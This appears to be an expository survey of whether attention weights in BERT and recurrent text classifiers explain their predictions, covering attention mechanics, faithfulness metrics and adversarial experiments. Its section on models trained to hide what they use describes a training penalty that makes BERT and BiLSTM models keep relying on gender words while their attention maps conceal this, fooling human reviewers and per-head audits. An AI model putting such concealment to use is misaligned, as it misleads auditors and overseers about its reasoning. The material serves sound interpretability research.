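# Single attention heads and layers as explanations in BERT-style transformers

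## Attention in BERT and in recurrent encoders, and how an explanation is tested

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented BERT, a neural network that processes text, in *BERT* (2018). Developers use it and close relatives such as RoBERTa and DistilBERT to classify text, for example to label posts as hateful or harmless and reviews as favorable or unfavorable. All of these models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each word in a text, attention computes numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each other word's vector (its list of numbers inside the network) enters the next step.

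These attention weights are easy to read off a model, and there is one per word, so people often show them as colored highlighting over the text and offer the picture as the reason for a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that its design "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. Researchers have disputed this at least since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that standard attention does not explain predictions. The dispute mixes the question of whether the highlighted words are the ones a person would give as the reason with the question of whether they are the ones the model used. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, but it remains the usual test bed. For example, *Disagreeing Rationales*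 (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only BERT models to allow comparison with earlier work.

### One attention head

Attention is a weighted sum. Take vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The output is

$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j .$$

By definition, a weight of .30 on a word means only that the model multiplies that word's vector by .30 and adds the result to the sum. How the weight relates to the prediction depends on how the model computed the vectors and how it uses the sum afterwards.

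BERT first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It puts a special token, [CLS], at the front and another, [SEP], at the end of each text segment. In BERT-base every token starts out as a vector $x_i$ of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is, where it stands and which segment it belongs to. An attention head multiplies each of these vectors by three matrices that it has learned in training:

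$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V .$$

The results are the query, the key and the value of position $i$, and the names come from looking things up. To compute the new vector for position $i$, the head compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$, including $i$ itself. The better the match, the more of the value $v_j$ goes into the sum. The comparison is a dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

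$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights for each query sum to 1. A head therefore cannot give every word a low weight, even when no word in the text is relevant to it.

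Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In BERT-base $d_k$ is 64, so a typical score would have a magnitude of around 8. Two scores that lie 8 apart give weights of about .9997 and .0003. The softmax hardly responds to small changes there, so the gradients become too small to train well. After division by 8, the same two scores lie 1 apart and give weights of about .73 and .27.

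Each layer of BERT-base runs twelve such heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The layer lays their twelve outputs of 64 numbers end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix:

$$\text{MultiHead} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_{12})\,W^O .$$

The layer then adds its input $x$ to the attention output through a residual connection. The resulting vector is $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{MultiHead}(x))$, where LayerNorm rescales the numbers to a standard range. Each position therefore carries its old vector forward, whatever the attention weights are. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, again with a residual connection around it, and the result goes to the next layer.

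BERT-base stacks twelve of these layers. The first layer mixes information from other words into the vector at the position of "dull", so from the second layer on, that vector no longer represents "dull" alone. This mixing is called contextualization, and in BERT the information can come from words on either side. After the last layer, a classifier takes only the final vector at [CLS], multiplies it by a matrix with one row per class, and applies a softmax to get a probability for each class.

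### Choosing a map

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total, and each head produces one row of weights, summing to 1, for every input token. The sentence "the plot was painfully dull" has seven tokens once BERT has added [CLS] and [SEP], if the tokenizer leaves each word whole. The model produces 144 × 7 = 1,008 rows for this sentence, and someone could present any of them as the explanation. An input of 128 tokens gives 18,432 rows. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads.

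Anyone who refers to "the attention" of BERT therefore has to pick a layer, a head and a query row. The most common choice is the [CLS] row of the last layer. One argument for it is that the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the last-layer rows of other tokens cannot affect the prediction. For the seven-token sentence, only 12 of the 84 rows in that layer matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, use this row as the simplest of three attention scores and note that it ignores how information travelled through the earlier layers. There, every row can matter, since any position may pass information to [CLS] later.

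Other researchers use different attention weights. *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) averages the [CLS] row over all heads of the last layer. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) uses the [CLS] row of layer 8, head 7, chosen after trying out layers and heads. Muscato and colleagues also try an average over all query rows, which measures how much weight a token receives from the whole text instead of from [CLS]. Two papers that report on "BERT attention" may therefore be using different numbers.

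### The recurrent classifier with one attention layer

Much of the early debate over attention as explanation concerned recurrent encoders, which are simpler than BERT. A recurrent encoder reads a text word by word, computing each hidden vector from the previous one and the new word. The usual kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, runs one LSTM from each end of the text and joins their two vectors at each word into one contextualized vector $h_t$.

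On top of this sits a single attention layer. In the version that Jain and Wallace studied, a function $\phi$ scores each $h_t$ against one query $Q$, a softmax makes weights of the scores, and the weighted sum goes directly to the output layer:

$$\hat\alpha = \text{softmax}(\phi(h, Q)), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \hat\alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha).$$

Here $\theta$ holds the learned parameters of the output layer and $\sigma$ turns its scores into a prediction. They tried two forms of $\phi$, the scaled dot product described above and an additive form, $\mathbf{v}^T \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q)$, with learned $\mathbf{v}$, $W_1$ and $W_2$.

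The query depends on the task. When the model compares two sentences, the query for attention over one sentence can be the vector of the other. When there is only one text, Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the query is either a trained vector that stays the same for all inputs or absent. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, also work with single texts, but their query is the last states of the two LSTMs, joined into one vector for the whole text.

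In any of these versions a single text has one query and one row of weights, so nobody has to choose a map. The path from weights to prediction is also short. Because the output layer of Jain and Wallace's model is linear up to $\sigma$, its score splits into one term per word:

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \hat\alpha_t \,(\theta \cdot h_t).$$

A position with weight 0 contributes nothing to this sum. A BERT head has no such equation, because its output passes through $W^O$, a residual connection, a feed-forward network and often several more layers before it reaches a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues replace the linear output layer with a small multilayer network, so the output no longer separates into one term per position, but the classifier still receives only the weighted sum.

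Even so, the recurrent map assigns weights to the vectors $h_t$, not to the words. The BiLSTM has already mixed information from neighboring words into each $h_t$, so "dull" can influence the prediction through the vector at "painfully" while its own position has a weight near 0. Bastings and Filippova argue more generally that attention weights describe one point in the computation, whereas an explanation in terms of input words has to cover the whole path from the words to the output. A position can also have a large weight when its $\theta \cdot h_t$ is close to 0 or pushes the prediction toward the opposite class.

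### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the definitions the field now mostly uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier labels "the plot was painfully dull" as a negative review, but only because most training reviews that mentioned a plot happened to be negative. It would label "the plot was wonderful" negative as well. A map that highlights "plot" is faithful to this classifier, but most readers would think the map was wrong. A map that highlights "painfully dull" looks right, but it would lead them to trust a classifier that mislabels positive reviews that mention a plot.

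Jacovi and Goldberg give a practical example of a text generator that is trained on human-written explanations and produces a justification for each prediction of another model. Its output will tend to sound reasonable because it learned to imitate those explanations, but nothing makes it match what the other model computed. They think plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge reads the explanation of a prediction about reoffending and believes that it describes the model's reasoning.

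They therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users better at a task does not test faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So experiments like that of Bhan and colleagues, who timed people classifying texts with colored words, can show that a map is useful to readers, but not that it is faithful.

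Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which it doesn't match the model. They ask instead for the degree to which a method is faithful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

### Two collections of human highlights

Researchers can measure plausibility without a new user study each time by comparing a map with words that annotators marked in advance. Two datasets are used repeatedly in this literature.

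*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds human explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers saw each pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation using those words. They were told to focus on non-obvious elements rather than on what the hypothesis repeats from the premise. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

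These instructions affect what counts as plausible. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", they favor "leans" and "touching" over "man" and "truck", though a model might well treat the repeated words as a sign that the hypothesis follows. SNLI also has known quirks. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, and a model that sees only the hypothesis can predict the label 67% of the time. In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) consider this useful for separating plausibility from faithfulness, because if a model exploits the quirks, a faithful attention map should look implausible to anyone who does not know about them. They also report that annotators highlighted only about 18% of the words.

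Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab for *HateXplain* and had three crowd workers label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words or phrases that could justify the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post on average, and the average post has 23.4 tokens. Normal posts have no highlights, so plausibility scores on HateXplain cover only hateful and offensive posts.

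Annotators do not always agree on which words to highlight. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of .49 for the highlights, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers therefore have to merge the highlights. Mathew and colleagues average them and apply a softmax, which gives a graded target. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a token if at least half of the annotators who gave highlights marked it. The same map can score differently against these two targets.

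### Scoring a map

Most of the measures in use come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that puts seven datasets with human rationales (the highlighted words) into one format. A toy example shows how the plausibility measures work. Suppose an attention map over the five words of the review, with the special tokens left out and the weights rescaled to sum to 1, looks like this, and a person has highlighted "painfully dull":

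| Word | Weight | Rank | In the human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | .30 | 1 | no |
| plot | .10 | 5 | no |
| was | .25 | 2 | no |
| painfully | .15 | 4 | yes |
| dull | .20 | 3 | yes |

**Token F1** needs a yes or no for each word, so one first has to select words from the map, for example by taking the highest-weighted words, as many as the person highlighted. Precision is the share of selected words that the person also highlighted, recall is the share of highlighted words that were selected, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. Here the top two words are "the" and "was", neither of which the person highlighted, so all three scores are 0. Selecting three words from the same weights adds "dull", which raises precision to 1/3, recall to 1/2 and F1 to .40.

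**IoU F1** is based on intersection over union, the number of words that the two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. A selection counts as a match only if this ratio exceeds .5, and the F1 is computed over matches. Because of this threshold, a small change in the selected words can change the score sharply. A map that selects "was painfully dull" has a ratio of 2/3 and counts as a match, while one that selects only "dull" has a ratio of 1/2 and counts as a miss, even though its token F1 is .67.

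**AUROC** does not require a cutoff. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as a threshold sweeps over the weights. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other word. The example has 2 × 3 = 6 such pairs. "Painfully" and "dull" each have a higher weight than "plot" but a lower weight than "the" and "was", so AUROC is 2/6, or .33. This is worse than a random map, which would score .5 on average.

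**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, is also measured by varying a threshold. It is commonly computed as average precision, the mean of the precision values at each highlighted word in the ranking. Precision is 1/3 at "dull", in third place, and 2/4 at "painfully", in fourth, so the average precision is about .42.

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC has no fixed chance level. In a ranking of five words, two highlighted words can occupy ten pairs of positions, and average precision has a mean of .59 across them, so .42 is again a poor result. Chance is far lower in long texts with few highlights. When DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random scores, AUPRC was .36 on e-SNLI and .014 on a set of medical articles that average 4,761 tokens. An AUPRC of .40 would therefore be barely above chance on e-SNLI but far above it on the medical articles. People do not reach 1 either, since individual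 e-SNLI annotators agree with the majority of annotators at an F1 of .80.

Within one text, AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the weights. A map with .21 on each of the two highlighted words and a little over .19 on each of the other three would score a perfect 1 on both, although a reader would see all five words in nearly the same shade.

For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and watch the prediction. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects. Then

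$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are removed, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, so a low value is good, despite the name. If the model gives "negative" a probability of .90 on the full review, .88 on "plot painfully dull" and .55 on "the was", the map's top two words, "the" and "was", have a comprehensiveness of .02 and a sufficiency of .35. Both scores are poor. If the model gives .50 to "the plot was" and .92 to "painfully dull", the person's two words have a comprehensiveness of .40 and a sufficiency of −.02. The negative value means that the model gives "negative" a slightly higher probability without the rest of the sentence. The calculation doesn't use the human rationale, and the person's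 words would score badly for the imaginary classifier that relied on "plot".

Attention weights are continuous, so these two measures also need a cutoff. ERASER sets it at the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, which is five tokens for HateXplain. A variant repeats the deletion for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. Muscato and colleagues also use a soft version that perturbs each token in proportion to its weight instead of deleting some tokens and keeping the rest.

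Deletion tests have their own weaknesses. A model trained on whole sentences has seen few inputs like "the was", and Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability of its prediction may fall because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. The tests also suit explanations in which each word contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg say the field relies on but do not themselves endorse. The assumption fails for "not dull", where each word's contribution depends on the other. Comprehensiveness can never exceed the model's original confidence, so a less confident model can score lower even if its explanations are equally good. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that their measures are the best possible, and they report scores for random selections as a baseline. On e-SNLI, random importance scores give a comprehensiveness of .08, which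 an attention map has to beat.

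## Experiments that alter the attention weights of recurrent classifiers

In 2019 several groups tested whether a model's predictions depended on its attention weights by changing the weights and keeping the text fixed, whereas deletion tests change only the text. Most of the groups used recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both expectations on BiLSTMs trained for twelve tasks, including sentiment, news topics, diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, question answering and SNLI.

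### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures. The gradient is how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is how far deleting the word moves the prediction. They compared the resulting rankings of the words with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. A τ of .40 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order.

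For the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients was about .39 on single sentences from movie reviews (the SST dataset), .37 on full reviews (IMDb), and only .08 to .13 on posts about hockey or baseball. These figures come from a revision that Jain and Wallace posted after the conference. The conference version has somewhat different figures, such as .44 for IMDb, but the same pattern. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to between .65 and .81 on the classification tasks. They suspected that the BiLSTM's contextualization caused its lower values.

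Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed much of the paper but found this part convincing. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, were not convinced. They compared attention with five newer methods for scoring input words, and compared those methods with each other. The five had an average τ with each other of .35 on a BiLSTM but .09 on DistilBERT, where their average τ with attention was .16. If poor agreement disqualified a method, at most one of the five could be acceptable on DistilBERT.

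In a longer follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) added that similar maps can rank words in unrelated orders. For one movie-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but their average τ was .01 because τ also counts the order of the words that hardly matter. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a single correct ranking exists, and they advise researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation.

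This objection is strongest for transformers. On a BiLSTM that reads single texts, the other methods agree fairly well. In the 2022 results of Neely and colleagues, LIME and Integrated Gradients, which work quite differently, have a τ of .65 on IMDb and .50 on SST, while attention has a τ of only .11 to .22 with either of them. This makes attention the outlier, though it doesn't prove attention wrong. On DistilBERT the other methods lack this agreement, so a low τ there is very weak evidence about attention.

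### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace froze a trained model's hidden vectors and replaced only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than .01 (.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

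$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, \bar\alpha), \qquad \bar\alpha = \tfrac12(\alpha + \alpha'),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about .69 when no word has weight in both sets.

One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The original attention map highlighted "waste", and the model's output was a firmly negative .01. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same output. Shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of .006. For many texts in every dataset, the search found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. The main exception was the discharge notes of patients with diabetes. A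 few words in these notes probably settle the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

This is partly arithmetic, since many different sets of weights give the same weighted average of the same numbers. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the search was therefore too easy. An IMDb review has 179 words on average and the output is one number, so the search could adjust about 179 weights, separately for each review, to hit one target. A real model has to compute its weights from the hidden vectors, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, and it might never produce the weights that the search found. Jain and Wallace concede this last point. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one explanation, and that the existence of another does not refute it.

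They proposed a harder test, which is to train a complete second model, the adversary $a$, against the original model $b$. For each text its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' class probabilities. The first term keeps the adversary's predictions close to the original's, the second makes its attention differ from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The adversary now has to meet both goals with one set of parameters for all texts.

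This was harder, but often still possible. On IMDb, an adversary reached a JSD of .62 with an F1 of .905, compared with .902 for the original model. On the diabetes notes, an adversary reached a JSD of .65, but its F1 was .690, compared with .775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is fairly easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but much less easy than the text-by-text search had suggested.

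"Attention is not not Explanation" also tested whether the models needed attention at all. With equal weights on all words, F1 fell from .775 to .706 on the diabetes notes but only from .964 to .960 on news topics. The paper dropped the news datasets from later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It also retrained the models with eight random seeds to measure how much attention normally varies. Attention hardly varied between seeds on SST but varied considerably on notes labelled negative for diabetes, so an adversarially trained model with different weights is less surprising there.

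Their last test moved the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and has no access to context. They imposed fixed weights on this model for each text, trained it, and measured its F1:

| Weights imposed on the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| None imposed (the model learns its own) | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
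| Weights from the original BiLSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| Weights from the adversary | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

The simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. They tend to fall on words that are evidence for the label even out of context. The simple model performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia dataset.

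This does not show that the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words. The IMDb adversary in the table had an F1 of .905, but the simple model scored only .700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary's BiLSTM had probably carried the evidence to the positions of uninformative words. An accurate model's attention map can therefore fail to show which words its accuracy came from.

### Removing weights until the prediction flips

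Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, which checked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors stand for. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. In the five-word review from the previous section, setting the weight on "the" (.30) to zero would change the weights on "plot", "was", "painfully" and "dull" to .14, .36, .21 and .29.

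The models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. The main one was a recurrent network whose final attention layer weights sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while removing a random other sentence changed it in 2% to 5%.

Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of the ranking downward until the prediction flipped, and judged a ranking better if the flip came sooner. Attention often did better than a random order. But in every model whose encoder mixed in context, the gradient ranking flipped the prediction first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The gradients were taken with respect to the attention weights, so both rankings ordered the same vectors, and Serrano and Smith did not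 treat either as the truth.

The number of removals needed to change the prediction also depended on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder and attention over single words, the prediction often changed only after a large share of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner with an encoder that looked only at the two nearest words on either side, and sooner still without any encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better. The attention mechanism was the same each time, so the recurrent encoder had apparently spread the evidence over many positions. This also fits the higher agreement that Jain and Wallace found for their word-by-word encoder.

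### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention off particular words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^T m),$$

where $m$ is 1 for the words to hide and 0 for all others, so that $\alpha^T m$ is the total attention on the hidden words. The penalty is 0 when they receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

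One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. A normally trained BiLSTM was 96.4% accurate and placed 50.3% of its attention on gender words such as "Ms." and "she". A BiLSTM trained with the penalty was just as accurate but placed 0.08% of its attention on them. A BiLSTM that never saw gender words was 93.3% accurate.

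The gap was much wider on a second task, identifying a person's gender in biographies that the researchers had labeled by their pronouns. Without pronouns, a BiLSTM got 63.3% right. With pronouns and the penalty, it got 100% right while putting almost no attention on the pronouns. When Pruthi and colleagues then set the pronouns' weights to zero, the model still classified over 99% correctly, because the recurrent encoder had passed the information to neighboring positions. A model without an encoder fell to about 50% in the same test. Its pronoun vectors had grown larger in training, so the pronouns could affect the prediction even with a tiny weight, but not with a weight of zero.

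The method did not always work on the BiLSTM. On movie reviews with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, hiding the review cut accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%.

Three graduate students looked at attention maps from the BiLSTMs that classified surgeons and physicians. They thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the normal maps, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the normal ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The study is very small, but it shows that a misleading map can look reasonable.

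Pruthi and colleagues ran BERT-base under different conditions. In every layer they blocked attention between the hidden words and the other words, so BERT could not pass information to neighbors as the BiLSTM had. Only [CLS] could attend to both groups, and no other token could attend to [CLS]. They penalized attention from [CLS] to the hidden words, either averaged over heads or in whichever head gave them the most. The results for the second version, with $\lambda$ at .1, were:

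| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal → penalized | Largest share in any head, normal → penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% → 97.1% | 99.7% → under .001% |
| Gender | 72.8% | 100% → 99.9% | 99.7% → under .001% |
| Review plus Wikipedia sentence | 50.4% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 96.2% → under .01% |
| Admission from reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% → 76.7% | 28.9% → .6% |

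BERT succeeded even on the reviews, where the BiLSTM had failed. So checking every head for suspicious words does not protect an auditor against a developer who trained the model to pass that check. The experiment does not show that BERT hides its use of words without being trained to, and Pruthi and colleagues did not trace how BERT kept using the words.

In the unpenalized model, gender words in the surgeon task received 13.9% of the attention from [CLS] on average over heads, but 99.7% in the head that gave them the most. An auditor could therefore conclude that gender played a minor part or that it was nearly all that mattered, depending on whether they looked at the average or at that single head.

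### Attention and the information in hidden vectors

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) report the most favorable result for attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They ranked the hidden vectors in each text by attention, then pooled the top-ranked vectors from all texts, the second-ranked vectors, and so on. For each pool, they estimated the mutual information between the vectors and the model's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If attention tracks information, the higher-ranked pools should carry more of it.

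They scored this with a version of Kendall's τ that gives extra weight to the top ranks. Averaged over datasets and encoders, τ was .80 for additive attention and .45 for scaled dot-product attention. A BiLSTM with additive attention scored highest, at .92. When they froze the hidden vectors and retrained the attention layer from scratch, τ stayed as high, so the layer does learn to find informative vectors.

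However, the pools combine a whole dataset, so a high τ does not guarantee a good ranking in any one text. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested hidden vectors rather than input words. Very different maps can also pass the test. When they trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, τ fell by .09 at most, even though the adversary for news topics had a JSD of .66 from the original, close to the maximum. When many positions carry the same information, different maps can pick out informative vectors.

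BERT's heads use scaled dot-product attention, which had the lowest score (.45). But the version in this experiment used one learned query for all texts and sat on top of a separate encoder, so its score is not an estimate for a BERT head.

### From one attention layer to 144 heads

Bastings and Filippova observed in 2020 that the debate mostly concerned simple BiLSTM text classifiers, which have a single attention mechanism, unlike transformers. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a later survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, identifies the kind of model used in 22 studies. Fourteen used recurrent networks and nine used transformers; five studies used both. The survey calls for more work on how single and multiple heads differ.

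The warning about contextualization also applies to BERT. In these experiments attention was a better guide when the encoder mixed the words less, and BERT's last layer comes after eleven layers of mixing. Experiments on transformers directly support two other conclusions. Developers can train BERT to hide its reliance on certain words from its attention maps, at least in the restricted version that Pruthi and colleagues used, and the DistilBERT results show that rank correlation is a poor test for transformers too.

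The finding that very different attention weights leave the prediction unchanged needs new evidence for BERT. Jain and Wallace could hold the hidden vectors fixed because their attention layer came directly before the output. In BERT, changing the weights in an early layer changes the vectors from which all later layers compute their weights, so the prediction could change more. Changing one head's [CLS] row in the last layer leaves the eleven other heads and the residual connection in place, so the prediction could change little even if attention as a whole is essential.

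Transformers seem to depend on their attention weights more than BiLSTMs do. Neely and colleagues trained both kinds of model with equal attention weights instead of learned ones. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell only from 66.7% to 65.9%, while DistilBERT's fell from 77.9% to 59.9%. On SST, whose inputs are single sentences, DistilBERT lost about two points. Bibal and colleagues describe a similar result by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that altering learned weights clearly hurts self-attention networks and models that compare two texts, but not recurrent classifiers of single texts. A transformer can need its learned attention weights without needing any particular head. Testing whether one head matters to a prediction requires changing that head while the others keep working.

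## Why one head's weights need not show which words a transformer uses

A transformer's structure gives several reasons to doubt that a head's weights show which words the model used, even without experiments that change the weights. By a late layer, the vector at a word's position no longer represents that word alone. A large weight can fall on a vector that contributes almost nothing, and quite different weights can produce the same output. Information also reaches the classifier by paths that a single head's weights don't capture. Each of these problems can occur without the others, and some depend on the length of the text or on the layer.

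### Positions that no longer stand for their words

Take a transformer with two layers of one head each, and for now ignore everything except the weighted sums. The text contains the words "film" and "dull". In the first layer, the position of "film" gives a weight of .5 to itself and .5 to "dull", while the position of "dull" gives all its weight to itself. In the second layer, [CLS] gives a weight of .8 to the position of "film" and .2 to the position of "dull". A map of the second layer would highlight "film" four times as strongly as "dull". But the vector at "film" is already half "dull", so the shares of the two words in the new [CLS] vector are

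$$\text{film: } .8 \times .5 = .4, \qquad \text{dull: } .8 \times .5 + .2 \times 1 = .6 .$$

"Dull" contributes more than "film", although the map ranks them the other way round.

A real layer also adds each position's old vector back through the residual connection. If the old vector and the attention output count equally, the vector at "film" is .75 "film" and .25 "dull" after the first layer. The shares in the second head's output are then .6 and .4, and the order no longer reverses. How far a head's weights differ from the words' shares in its output therefore depends on how much of its own word each position keeps.

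Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in pretrained BERT-base with a method they call Hidden Token Attribution. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token's vector $x_i$, and divided by the total over all tokens:

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert} .$$

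The measurements covered 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. An equal share would be about 1.7%, so the original token still contributed far more than the average other token. In the last two layers, however, some other token contributed the most at 30% of positions. Most of the contributions from other tokens came from nearby ones, with exceptions such as [CLS].

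Brunner and colleagues also found that the vectors remain recognizable. They trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, and with it matched 93% of the last-layer vectors to the right token in the sentence. The two findings are compatible because a vector can keep a clear trace of its original word even when most of its content came from elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to label a position with its word, but an attention weight on that position applies to everything in the vector, not just the part that came from the word.

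These shares measure sensitivity, and a word can change a vector a lot in directions that a classifier later ignores. The model was also not fine-tuned for any classification task. The figures show that the weights in a late-layer attention map apply to heavily mixed vectors, but not how often the mixing changes which word ranks highest.

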